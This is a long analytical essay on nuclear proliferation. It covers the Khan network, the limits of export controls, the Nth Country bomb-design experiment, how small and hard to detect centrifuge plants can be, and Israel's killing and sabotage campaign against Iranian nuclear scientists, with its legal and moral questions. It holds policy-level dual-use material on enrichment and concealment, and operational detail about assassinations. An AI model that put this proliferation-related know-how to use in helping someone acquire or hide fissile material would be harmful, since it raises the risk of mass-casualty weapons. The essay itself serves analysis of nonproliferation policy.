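Urs Tinner, one of the informants, spent just over four years in prison, almost all of it while the Swiss were investigating him. His brother Marco spent nearly two and a half. Their father, whom the judges considered the ringleader of the three, spent five months in custody and received two years' probation. Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer who organised equipment for Libya in South Africa, was sentenced to five and a half years and served two. Two of his partners there received suspended sentences of up to 18 years and spent most of five years under house arrest. Malaysia held Tahir for four years under an internal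 security law without charging him.

Khan spent several years confined to his home, and Pakistan did not prosecute any of his Pakistani colleagues. The IAEA had learned in Iraq that it could lose a lot of time by not speaking to the right person, but Pakistan would not let it question Khan in person. Inspectors could only send him written questions.

Some of the suppliers who never faced trial had been deceived about what they were making, but Albright and Rietz also count half a dozen of Khan's closest associates among those who escaped justice. They believe the Swiss case will deter others. That seems optimistic, because a dealer who read about the case would learn that most of the network went unpunished.

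### Whether controlling goods would have been enough

Better export controls would have hindered Khan. South Africa and Turkey belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, yet companies there made or assembled centrifuge equipment for Libya. Their countries' membership let these companies import parts from other members with almost no checks on the final use. Most of the machinery for Libya's own workshop came from Europe. If all these governments had enforced their existing rules, Libya's plant would have taken much longer to build and might never have worked.

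Libya was also held back by a shortage of components that were hard to make. It never received the rotating parts for its advanced centrifuges, and the other parts were useless without them. A South African workshop had tried to make the rotors and failed. Nineteen years after Khan's first offer, Libya had spent about $100 million and still had no working enrichment plant. Albright and Hinderstein thought it could have finished one in another four or five years if nobody had exposed the network. This supports the chokepoint claim, because even a customer with plenty of money and an experienced supplier found it hard to produce fissile material.

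Controls on goods were much weaker in Malaysia, where the police found SCOPE had broken no law. The aluminium was not a controlled item, and Malaysia's nuclear licensing law did not cover the finished parts. The police showed photographs of the seized parts to Malaysian nuclear experts, who said the parts could belong to many industrial or household devices. The police concluded that an inspector could not have recognised the parts without knowing about the secret network.

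The Malaysian police had an interest in clearing a Malaysian company. American and European officials said the parts were highly sophisticated and had few uses apart from enrichment (Taipei Times, 2004). But even if a specialist could have identified them, somebody first had to open the right containers. Suppose a port handles a million containers a year, five of them hold centrifuge parts, and officers open 1% at random. The officers have about a 5% chance of opening at least one of the five (1 − 0.99^5). If an informant names the ship, that chance rises to near certainty, at least for the containers he knows about.

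If a catch-all rule like the one the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted in 2004 had applied in Malaysia, officials could legally have stopped the shipments, but the rule would not have given them a reason to block an oil-parts order from Dubai. After the scandal, SCOPE's spokeswoman said the company would have no reason to refuse a similar order.

Even perfect export controls in other countries would not have caught some of what Khan sold. He ran the laboratory that held Pakistan's used centrifuges, and according to Tahir he sent some machines and uranium to Libya by air directly from Pakistan, so no foreign licensing office would have seen them. The designs could be carried in a bag or on a disk. Pakistan was outside both the NPT and the suppliers' group, and its government denied for years that its scientists were trading illegally.

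Controlling goods alone could probably have delayed Libya for years, but it could not have stopped the early sales to Iran or revealed who was behind them. Intelligence on people identified those responsible, and the agencies had much of it long before they used it. The Dutch security service had wanted to arrest Khan 28 years before the BBC China reached Taranto.

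## The gas centrifuge and the spread of bomb-making knowledge

Libya's failure to build a working enrichment plant may mean that fissile material is hard to make, or only that Libya was bad at making it. The chokepoint claim holds only if fissile material is hard to make and remains so, because controlling a scarce input works only while others can't easily produce it.

### A bomb design from published sources

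In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design an atomic bomb. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment because American analysts no longer knew how many countries might get the bomb. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* quotes the project's aim, which was to see whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from unclassified information.

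According to the National Security Archive (2025), an American research group that publishes declassified documents, the physicists could use open literature and the laboratory's computers but had to avoid anything secret. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because an experienced designer's facial expression might have revealed whether they were on the right track.

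The work took three years instead of the planned one year. After Dobson and Selden gave their last briefing, James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. They had chosen the harder of two basic designs, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two reviewers said that a real government might have cared more about quick results, so three years may overstate the time a country would need.

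The experiment suggests that secrecy is a weak barrier to designing a bomb. The physicists thought they had an advantage over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos because they knew a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of published research. No government can now make that knowledge secret again. The American government still tries to protect other knowledge about weapon design, and its censors have blacked out the list of publications the team used. Protecting this knowledge also meant vetting the people who had it. The government gave the physicists security clearances because American law treated any weapon design they produced as secret from the moment they wrote it down, even if they had worked it out for themselves.

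The experiment did not test whether a small country could manufacture a bomb, because nobody built one. The team's report estimated that producing the plutonium would take a complex costing about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. Two or three physicists had designed the bomb. The plutonium would therefore have cost far more than the design, which supports the chokepoint claim.

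Some experts also had less confidence in the design than its designers did, according to the Nuclear Museum, but most of the official critique remains secret. Frank thought that not just any three physicists could have done the job, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. A real small country would also have had no one in Frank's role to tell it whether its design was any good.

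### Why centrifuge plants are easier to hide

The 1946 board had warned that plants would not always have to be as enormous as those at Oak Ridge, and the gas centrifuge proved it right. The main Oak Ridge plant used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter uranium-235 crosses slightly more easily. Each barrier separates the isotopes very little, so the gas must pass through a great many. In a centrifuge, spinning presses the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall of the tube. One pass separates the isotopes at least 50 times as effectively as a pass through a diffusion barrier, so a centrifuge plant needs far fewer steps and much less power.

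The blogger Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes a comparison of the two methods by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had advised the State Department. At its wartime peak the diffusion plant employed some 12,000 people, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and make enough uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

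Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) explain in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* why centrifuge plants are hard for inspectors to find. From outside, a plant can look like any other industrial building. It uses about as much electricity per square metre as a food-service building, while a diffusion plant uses more than 60 times as much. It also leaks so little gas that air sampling is not a practical way to find one unless inspectors already have a good idea where it is.

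A declared centrifuge plant big enough to fuel one commercial power reactor could instead make HEU for dozens of bombs a year, and its owner could switch before other governments had time to respond. Yet a government has a legitimate reason to want such a plant, because it secures the country's fuel supply. Enriching at home at three times the market price would raise the cost of nuclear electricity by less than 10%. The NPT allows the plant if the IAEA can inspect it, so other governments have to judge what its owner intends.

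### What one returning prisoner knew

The Manhattan Project gave up on centrifuges because they kept breaking down. After the war, the Soviet Union solved the problem with a much simpler machine, which captured German and Austrian specialists, including Gernot Zippe, helped develop. The United States learned about the design from Zippe. American intelligence officers intercepted him when the Soviets released him in 1956, he briefed American officials the next year, and from 1958 he rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia.

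Officials immediately worried about who else could build a gas centrifuge. In 1960 Union Carbide, a government contractor, reported that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small, secret centrifuge plant for a few weapons. Union Carbide was then asked to try the technology itself. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a team of no more than 15 people, starting from the Soviet design, had a linked group of centrifuges working within 15 months.

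Union Carbide also estimated how long different countries would need to build a centrifuge plant for weapons, and became less pessimistic after four years of further work:

| Type of country, with examples from 1960 | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate | 1964 estimate, with some knowledge of American work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial (West Germany, Sweden) | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate (Israel, Brazil) | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
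| Non-industrial (Cuba, Egypt) | 8 years, with foreign help | Not possible alone | 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

By these estimates, secrecy could delay an industrial country by about three years and an intermediate one by two. Such delays are useful, but secrecy would not stop either kind of country from building a plant. Union Carbide thought that only the poorest countries needed help from abroad to build one at all.

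Even this delay depended on other governments keeping the secret. West German and Dutch engineers were developing centrifuges openly for commercial use, and American officials recognised that classifying American work would achieve little if the Germans kept publishing. The State Department expected West Germany to resist classifying its research, because sudden secrecy might make its neighbours suspect a weapons programme. TIME's *Atoms at Retail* reported that no expert believed the knowledge could be "regulated away".

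### Kemp's case against relying on supply controls

Half a century later Kemp tried to settle the matter by studying the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewing technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he found 14 countries had succeeded with minimal technical and human resources. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, gives a slightly different count from the same study, with 13 of 20 states managing without outside help. By either count, about two-thirds did not need the kind of help Khan provided.

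Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that bomb technology has stood still while ordinary industry has improved. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and nearly every country can now match the workshops of that time. A government can therefore build one without foreign help or any material that export controls could deny it. If it can also hide the plant, institutions that concentrate on technology will be inadequate. Kemp thinks the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, when the suppliers' group was just starting work.

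He would keep export controls because they still make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges and to use other routes to a bomb, and they can worsen the problems of a badly organised country such as Libya. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, adds that controls force a government to develop centrifuges itself and spend time fixing what goes wrong.

Kemp's count is better evidence about countries that already had good engineers than about the rest. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges independently, but their success is weak evidence of what Libya could do. His conclusion about developing countries depends on the further claim that their industry has caught up. A government also needs to keep many machines running together long enough to make a bomb's worth of HEU, which is harder than getting a few to work.

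Iran does not fit his argument well. It received centrifuge designs and parts in 1987 but did not begin testing its first complete group of 164 linked machines until April 2006. Diplomacy accounts for some of those 19 years, since Iran suspended enrichment from late 2003 to January 2006, but Union Carbide's team of 15 had linked its machines in 15 months.

### Skill that drawings do not carry

One explanation for such delays is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work alongside others who can already do it, and which they often cannot put into words. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, can go into a document or a computer file. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used historical records and designers' recollections to argue that building nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge.

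In The Independent, they gave an example from the Manhattan Project. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy once somebody had produced the material. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if all the designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", and a later government would have to reinvent much of the work even if it had the old documents. The Nth Country Experiment does not refute this, because its physicists did only the part of the job that can be done on paper, and the laboratory deliberately cut them off from the people who knew the rest.

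Iraq's centrifuge programme fits the argument better. It began in 1987 and floundered at first, but several disaffected German engineers helped Iraq build a modified version of an early European machine and test it by January 1991. Iran, which had drawings and parts from 1987, took much longer to get 164 centrifuges running, although the comparison is rough because testing one machine is much easier.

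If skill is scarce, it can slow the spread of the bomb even after the designs have leaked. But this reply to Kemp does not show that controlling chokepoints is enough, because the scarce input is now a group of experienced people, and a government can control it only by knowing who they are and whom they work for. The Western grants to Soviet weapons scientists were based on this reasoning.

### Badly run programmes

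The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, attributes the delays to management. Foreign Policy In Focus' *When Nuclear Weapons Programs Fail to Ripen* cites a count in which all seven countries that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded fairly quickly, but only three of the ten that started later have got a bomb. The difference is unlikely to be luck, because if the ten successes had fallen at random among the 17 projects, all seven early ones would have succeeded only about once in 160 times.

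Hymans told The Diplomat (2012) that most of the early projects belonged to states with professional civil services, where scientists could work to their own standards. Most later ones belonged to rulers who governed through personal loyalty. Such rulers interfere and play favourites, which destroys the professionalism the work depends on. Yugoslavia's leader Tito ordered his generals to produce a bomb after India's 1974 test, but the programme was badly organised and had lost scientists to the West. In China, by contrast, Mao Zedong let a gifted manager, Nie Rongzhen, run the project freely, and it succeeded in about five years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013).

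The count alone cannot show that management was the deciding factor, because inspections and export controls expanded after 1970 and the later projects faced obstacles that the earlier ones did not. Hymans accepts that these measures have had an effect in recent years but thinks the internal causes matter more.

Hymans and Kemp both say that the hard part is now running a research programme, but Kemp expects this to stop only a few governments. They differ mainly on how much organisation a bomb still requires. The failures Hymans describes were mostly large projects, and a ruler whose interference would ruin a workforce of thousands might not interfere with a team of 15 good engineers. If Kemp is right about the size of the team, bad management is a less dependable barrier than it was.

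### Lasers

Laser enrichment, which uses light tuned to affect uranium-235 but not uranium-238, could again make it easier to produce material for bombs. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* discusses a commercial laser plant in which the American-Japanese company GE Hitachi invested. If lasers proved cheaper than centrifuges, the company would make large profits, but consumers would gain little, because enrichment typically accounts for no more than 5% of the cost of electricity. The paper calls the proliferation risk "extremely hard to evaluate". Much of that risk depended on whether commercial success in the United States would encourage other countries to develop laser enrichment too.

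The centrifuge is a discouraging precedent, because Khan learned about it at Urenco, a legitimate business. But one precedent doesn't show that lasers would spread the same way. A small, efficient laser plant would be a serious problem for inspectors only if many countries could build and maintain the lasers.

### What remains when production gets easier

Both sides of this argument would accept that the scarcity of fissile material offers less protection as the material becomes easier to make. Governments then have to find out who is trying to make it or persuade them not to want it.

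Smaller enrichment plants are also harder to discover. Suppose each worker at a secret plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of telling a foreign government about it. With 12,000 workers, somebody will almost certainly talk within a year. With 40, the chance is about 4% in a year and 33% over ten years. A small plant has fewer people who might talk, and it also lacks the enormous buildings and power lines that used to reveal enrichment. Intelligence agencies would have to watch likely specialists more closely to compensate.

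Persuasion doesn't require watching anyone, and Kemp thinks it has already done much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Most of the countries that learned to build centrifuges never built a bomb. He suggests that they valued their trade and security ties more, and that many came to see giving up nuclear weapons as part of being a responsible country. If so, the chokepoint explains less of why there are so few nuclear states than people assume, because some of these countries could have made the material and chose not to.

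Kemp recommended reducing the threats that make governments want a bomb, and making people despise leaders who seek one instead of admiring them. This may work with Sweden, but it is much less promising with a government that thinks a bomb would save it from invasion. Kemp regarded Iran and North Korea as the difficult cases.

Iran also shows why a country's ability to enrich uranium may be permanent once learned. By early 2025, advanced centrifuges outnumbered the basic model among those in use at Iran's declared sites, and Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* describes the knowledge behind them as impossible to reverse. Other governments can bomb the machines or demand that Iran give them up, but the engineers who built them could build more. Iran's enemies therefore tried to destroy the expertise by killing the people who had it.

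## The killing of Iranian nuclear scientists and sabotage of the programme

Plans to kill nuclear scientists predate the nuclear bomb. In autumn 1942 two physicists in the United States suggested kidnapping Werner Heisenberg, the German most likely to build a bomb for Hitler. By December 1944 the idea had become a plan to kill him, as Tobey (2020) recounts in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Moe Berg, an American intelligence officer, attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich with a pistol in his pocket and orders to put him out of action if he gave any sign that a German bomb was close. Heisenberg gave no such sign, and Berg let him live. Hans Bethe, one of the two physicists, said in 1993 that the idea had made no sense by 1944, because the Allies knew by then that little was going on in Germany.

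In 1962 Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, killed Heinz Krug, whose company bought parts for Egypt's missile programme. It also tried to kill an electronics expert who had worked on German rockets during the Second World War. The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark have collected nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which a government captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction. They write in Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* that most of the targets since 1950 worked for Egypt, Iraq or Iran.

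### The killings before 2025

| Date | Person | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | Ardeshir Hosseinpour, physicist | Died, reportedly of gas poisoning |
| 12 January 2010 | Masoud Alimohammadi, physicist | A bomb on a parked motorbike killed him |
| 29 November 2010 | Majid Shahriari, nuclear engineer | A similar bomb killed him |
| 29 November 2010 | Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, physicist | A separate bomb wounded him |
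| 23 July 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad, electrical engineer | Two gunmen shot him |
| January 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | A magnetic mine on his car killed him |
| November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, head of weapons research | A remote-controlled machine gun killed him |

Hosseinpour's death may have been an industrial accident. The others were plainly attacks, and the attackers had studied their victims' routines. The National Interest's *How Israel Tried to Destroy Iran's Nuclear Program* (2018) describes someone watching Alimohammadi walk to his car and pressing a button as he opened the door. For Fakhrizadeh, the attackers smuggled the gun into Iran in pieces, assembled it there and fired it by satellite link, according to Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*

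Iran blamed Israel, the United States and Britain for the early attacks, and all three denied involvement. In an essay first published in early 2012, Tobey called responsibility for the attacks an unsolved mystery. Later accounts, including Al Majalla's, simply name Mossad. Israel has never formally admitted any of the killings in the table. The case against it rests on motive, journalists' sources and its later actions. In June 2025 it openly killed Abbasi-Davani, who had survived a bombing in 2010.

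The number of scientists killed is uncertain. The table lists six, while Jordan and Whitlark count ten between 2007 and June 2025. Al Majalla gives five for 2010 to 2012 alone, perhaps because it includes Abbasi-Davani, who survived the attack on him.

### Sabotaging the machines

Iran's enemies also attacked its equipment. In the early 2010s the Stuxnet computer program, which Al Majalla describes as a joint American and Israeli weapon, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz by making them spin too fast. AFP's *Israel says strikes killed 9 Iran nuclear scientists. IAEA assessment continues* (2025) reports that another attack damaged the site in April 2021 and that Iran called it Israeli sabotage. The CIA had earlier used the Tinner family to pass faulty parts to Iran.

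Sabotage of this kind kills no one if it works as planned, and the attacker can deny it. But the damage does not last, because Iran can make new centrifuges. Stuxnet may have delayed or reduced Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium, but it did not stop Iran from producing it.

Weaponisation is harder than enrichment to sabotage from a distance, because much of it is calculation and small-scale testing, with no equivalent of a centrifuge hall to attack. According to Al Majalla, this is why Israel concentrated on the people who did that work. Enrichment had become very hard to reverse, but Iran had not finished designing a warhead.

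### June 2025

Early on 13 June 2025, as Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, it also struck the homes of nine scientists in Tehran. Mint's *How Israel Killed Iran's Top Nuke Scientists* (2025) cites people familiar with the operation, who said the strikes came close together so that nobody could go into hiding. Earlier attackers had mostly caught scientists in or near their cars, and these men apparently believed they were safe at home. Israeli planners called the operation Narnia because many of their colleagues had thought the plan was a fantasy.

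This time Israel claimed responsibility immediately. The number of scientists it killed depends on who is counting:

- On 14 June the Israeli army announced nine dead and published their names.
- It later extended its list to eleven. One of the additions was Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, who had survived a strike on 13 June that killed his 17-year-old son. A second strike killed him eleven days later.
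- On 23 June Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, gave a total of at least 14, in an interview that appeared in Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025).
- In July an American research group counted 19, or "almost 20", in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*.

The Institute reached 19 by adding eight people named in Iranian media to the army's eleven. It could find no link between any of the eight and either of the organisations at the centre of Israel's accusations, the Amad Plan and SPND. The Amad Plan was Iran's project to build a bomb, and it officially ended in 2003 or 2004. SPND is the defence research organisation that Fakhrizadeh founded, and Western governments regard it as Amad's successor.

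Some of the eight were probably not targets. One was the wife of a man on the army's list, and another was a young specialist in artificial intelligence who died after a building opposite his home exploded. The Institute may also have counted one man twice, because Ali Bekai Karimi, another of the eight, has nearly the same name as Ali Bakouei Ketrimi, one of the eleven. Eleven is therefore the best figure for the weapons scientists Israel says it killed. The higher totals come closer to counting everyone with a scientific career who died, but they still leave out most of the relatives and neighbours.

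### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The first strikes killed Hossein Jabal Amelian, the head of SPND. In late March another strike killed Ali Fouladvand, who was in charge of its research, and eight other people in the same building.

Mohammad Reza Kia, whose funeral was also in late March, was much less prominent. The CNN reporters Salem and Shalev, in *Before winding down the war*, found little about him beyond a few research papers and a doctoral place in nuclear engineering from 2010 to 2017. His mother said he had died in an attack. An Israeli security source told the reporters that the targets now included people in laboratories "and also the ranks that could replace them".

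The evidence about who was responsible is weaker than for 2025. Israel's army announced that it had bombed Minzadehei, a secret site near Tehran where it said scientists were working on weapons. On the deaths of individual scientists, Salem and Shalev write only that Israel appears to have taken the lead, including against minor figures. They call the number of scientists killed "countless" but name only three.

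### How Israel chose whom to kill

An Israeli commander who helped plan the 2025 killings said in FRONTLINE's *Strike on Iran* (2026) that his unit listed about 100 scientists, then narrowed the list to the "most valuable targets" by analysing how much each mattered to a weapons programme. He said the planners then gathered enough intelligence on each target to direct a strike at "the level of an apartment". According to Al Majalla, by November 2024 Israel had marked ten people and was following their movements and recording where they lived.

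Israeli intelligence watched about 100 people because of what they knew and where they had worked. Most of them had probably never met the people watching them. Killing such a person was Israel's equivalent of what a supervisor at an American weapons plant can do by taking away the access of an employee whom the supervisor doubts.

Much of the information needed for a first list was public or already held by Israel. In January 2018 Mossad agents took about 110,000 documents on the Amad Plan from a Tehran warehouse. Some are meeting records that show who attended. The Institute used these records, with university posts and joint publications, to write its profiles of the dead.

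Iran has long blamed international organisations for attacks on its scientists. In September 2011 Abbasi-Davani, by then head of its Atomic Energy Organisation, told the IAEA's General Conference that UN and EU sanctions documents had published the names and addresses of scientists who were later attacked. He also urged the IAEA to "clear its name". Tobey found the speech hard to follow in translation, but he read it as holding the agency partly responsible and noted that Abbasi-Davani offered no evidence.

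Abbasi-Davani had a point about the sanctions lists. The Security Council had listed him in 2007, three years before a bomb wounded him. According to the Institute's profiles, seven of the eleven men on the Israeli army's list were under UN or American sanctions when they died. The United States had sanctioned Seddighi Saber only in May 2025.

This does not show that the lists led Israel to them. A sanctions office and a military planner may use the same intelligence, and would then pick many of the same people for different reasons. The profiles mention no sanctions against the other four, so Israel evidently had other sources. Sanctions lists also don't record which room a person sleeps in. The lists may matter more because they publicly identify a particular professor as having worked on weapons, which makes it easier to justify killing him afterwards.

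The charge that inspectors leaked names has less support, but information shared with the IAEA did become public. In December 2011 the Associated Press, citing diplomats, reported that Iran had identified Asghar Hashemitabar to the agency as working in the nuclear programme. A few months later a German newspaper, citing intelligence sources, named Seddighi Saber as a scientist known to the IAEA. Israel killed both men in 2025. The IAEA reports to its member governments, which have their own diplomats and intelligence services, so a name could have reached a newspaper without an inspector leaking it. Israel could also have learned both names from the stolen archive.

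### Whether the killings delayed a bomb

Zarka told the Associated Press that the dead scientists "basically had everything in their mind". He said losing the whole group had set Iran back "by quite a number of years".

The Institute agrees that the damage could last, and gives better reasons. The killings before 2025 were isolated, so others could take over the work. In 2025 Israel killed many senior people at once, destroyed workshops and apparently a copy of the weapons archive in a Tehran basement, and warned other scientists on social media that they would die if they worked on a bomb. The Institute also thinks that, because the project was so secret, only a few people would have known how all the parts fitted together. Nine of the eleven had worked on Amad, and their average age was 60. They were among the few Iranians who had taken part in a full-scale attempt to build a bomb, and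 some of their skill could not be learned from documents.

Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who specialised in nonproliferation, expects Iran to recover. He said the blueprints will still exist and people from "the next league down" will "get the job done eventually".

The stolen archive gives his argument some support by showing that Iran prepared for this problem. Over eight days in August and September 2003, Amad's leaders discussed how to make the project smaller and less visible without losing the ability to build a bomb. Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, a physicist whom Israel killed in 2025, wanted to document all past work. Alimohammadi wanted to keep the best staff together. They planned to do openly any work they could explain as ordinary science and hide the rest. Several of the eleven spent the next twenty years teaching at universities, where they could pass on related skills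 and find recruits. Since many of them were close to retirement, Iran must have expected to replace them soon anyway. Nobody outside Iran knows how much they had taught their successors.

Iranian officials have an interest in playing down the loss. Mohammad Eslami, who heads the Atomic Energy Organisation, told FRONTLINE that the killings had "zero impact" because the dead were lecturers who did not work for his organisation. That does little to answer Israel's accusation, since SPND was part of the defence establishment, not of Eslami's organisation. His claim also seems wrong, because the Institute lists one of the eleven, Seyed Amir Hossein Feghhi, as a deputy head of the Atomic Energy Organisation. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, where five of the dead had taught, was more candid, saying that the gap would take time to fill but that Iran could fill it.

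Estimates of the delay range from months to many years. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collects several made in the weeks after the June attacks. The latest comes from Ephraim Asculai, who worked for Israel's Atomic Energy Commission for more than forty years and spoke to Arutz Sheva for *The threat from Isfahan* in November 2026.

| Who and when | Estimate | What it measures |
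|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 | "Maybe a few months" | Delay to the programme from the American strikes |
| Rafael Grossi of the IAEA, June 2025 | A "matter of months" | Time until Iran could enrich again |
| Pentagon, July 2025 | One to two years | Delay to the programme from the strikes |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, June 2025 | "Many years" | Delay to a weapon from all the strikes |
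| Joshua Zarka, June 2025 | "Quite a number of years" | Delay from the loss of the scientists |
| Nicole Grajewski, Sciences Po, April 2026 | One to two years | Time to build a weapon if the war stopped |
| Ephraim Asculai, November 2026 | Perhaps only two or three more years | Delay from the military damage |

These figures are more consistent than they seem, because a country might enrich uranium again within months and still need years to build a weapon. Only Zarka's estimate is about the scientists, and he was defending his government's decision to kill them. Asculai's view is more telling, because he thinks the attacks caused a substantial delay but still believes that Iran has "all the personnel required and all the knowledge".

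### Why the delay is so hard to measure

A bomb needs both fissile material and a working device, and a country can prepare them at the same time. Suppose the uranium would take 6 months and the device 12, so the bomb would be ready in 12 months. If killing the designers adds 12 months to the work on the device, the bomb takes 24 months. But if bombing has also put the uranium out of reach for 30 months, the bomb takes 30 months either way, and killing the designers adds no delay. The value of the killings therefore depends on what has happened to Iran's uranium, which inspectors cannot check. Pavel Podvig, an analyst in Geneva, likewise said that "the key element is the material".

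Iran may also not have had an active bomb project for the killings to delay. American intelligence agencies assessed in 2025 that Iran was not actively trying to build a bomb, and Grossi said that his inspectors had found no credible information that it was developing one. If both were right, the killings delayed only Iran's ability to build a bomb if it chose to. Zarka maintained that Iran "would have had a bomb a long time ago" without the earlier setbacks. But Iran itself scaled down Amad in 2003, and the 2015 nuclear deal limited its enrichment for several years. Sanctions, sabotage, diplomacy and Iran's own caution all acted in the same period as the assassinations, so the effect of the killings is hard to isolate.

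A study of many countries could in principle help. Whitlark had identified 48 killings when she presented her research with Jordan at the Notre Dame International Security Center, and she said that 48 "isn't many" for a strategy that works. But Jordan's curriculum vitae at Georgia Tech lists their paper as work in progress, and there seems to be no peer-reviewed estimate of how much such killings delay a nuclear programme. In their public article, the two conclude that killing scientists may cause delay but is unlikely to end a programme. Any such study will also be complicated by governments' tendency to attack the programmes that worry them most. If those programmes later do well, the killings may have failed, or the programmes may have been the strongest to begin with.

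Israel also hoped the killings would frighten others away from weapons work. Zarka expected anyone whom Iran asked to join a future weapons project to "think twice about it". Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, told Fox News in April 2026 that fear might make successors less willing to take part, although he considered the full effect of the campaign unclear. Iran moved surviving scientists and their families to guarded villas and replaced those who taught. If they have stopped teaching altogether, this may slow the training of the next generation even if no more scientists are killed.

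The bombing of Minzadehei suggests that the killings did not deter every Iranian scientist. By the Israeli army's own account, a group of scientists was secretly working on weapons there within nine months of the June killings. Satellite pictures from September and early October 2026, after the bombing, showed cleared rubble and regular traffic (The Times of Israel, *Satellite photos show ‘significant’ renewed activity at Iranian nuclear site*, 2026). The Institute, which published the pictures, thinks Iran may be restoring its ability to develop weapons. The parked cars in the pictures show that people have returned, but not what they are doing. If the army and the Institute are right, Iran can still find people to do this work after two rounds of killings.

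The attacks may also have strengthened Iran's desire for a bomb. On 12 November 2026 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, urged the government to consider leaving the NPT and revising its defence doctrine, according to the Russian news site The Insider. By then the war had killed a supreme leader and more than a thousand civilians, so this shift can't be attributed to the deaths of scientists.

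Killing experts also does nothing to stop Iran from getting help abroad. Al Majalla reports that scientists connected with SPND secretly visited Russian military research institutes at least twice in 2024. Davenport warned in April 2026 that if Iran's government collapsed, its nuclear scientists might sell their expertise abroad, as Western governments feared Soviet scientists would in the 1990s.

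### Whether it was lawful or right

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, forbids deliberately killing civilians except while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. Members of the armed forces do not have this protection, so the legality of the 2025 killings depends partly on each victim's position. Seddighi Saber was reportedly a senior officer in the Revolutionary Guards. Ahmadreza Zolfaghari, another of the eleven, was a professor who, by one account based on government sources, advised SPND and led a military submarine project.

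Steven David, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, considers the scientists legitimate targets because they were helping a government that calls for Israel's elimination get the means to carry it out. The usual objection is that research on a weapon that does not yet exist contributes at most indirectly to hostilities. A looser standard would make engineers at any arms company legitimate targets, even at home. Laurie Blank, a specialist in humanitarian law at Emory University, said in June 2025 that outsiders knew too little about the scientists' work or Israel's intelligence to reach a firm conclusion.

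The killings before 2025 are harder to defend legally because they happened outside open war. Tobey noted that scientists, unlike terrorists, pose no immediate threat of violence and presumably obey their own country's laws. He thought the world would become more dangerous and less just if every government felt entitled to kill foreigners who improved their country's weapons. But he expected a government that feared nuclear destruction to set these concerns aside, and he stressed that this was a prediction, not a justification.

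The moral case for killing scientists is that a few deaths might prevent a nuclear attack, or a war that would kill far more people. That case was stronger when assassination looked like an alternative to bombing, before Israel did both in 2025 and 2026.

The argument also assumes that the victims chose their work freely. Siegfried Hecker and Abbas Milani of Stanford University, in an article excerpted in Stanford FSI's *Hecker & Milani*, pointed out that Iran's government had intimidated and even imprisoned nuclear scientists. Some of the people Israel warned to stop may have been no more able to refuse than the Iraqi scientists who would not talk to inspectors alone. Others were clearly willing, such as Abbasi-Davani, who had said on Iranian television that he would work on nuclear weapons if asked.

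By all accounts, many of the dead had no part in weapons work. The strike on Tehranchi's sixth-floor home, in a Tehran building known as the Professors' Complex, destroyed everything from the third floor to the ninth. Iraj Rasooli, a microbiologist on the third floor, told FRONTLINE that the strike killed his daughter, son-in-law and grandson. He knew Tehranchi as a physicist and university head, and another relative said the family had no idea Tehranchi was important to the government.

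The Israeli commander said that his unit had done everything possible to limit deaths among bystanders. But the planners chose to attack people at home with a weapon that had roughly the force of a 500-pound bomb, so they must have expected to kill families and neighbours. A bomb on a car in 2010 put far fewer bystanders at risk.

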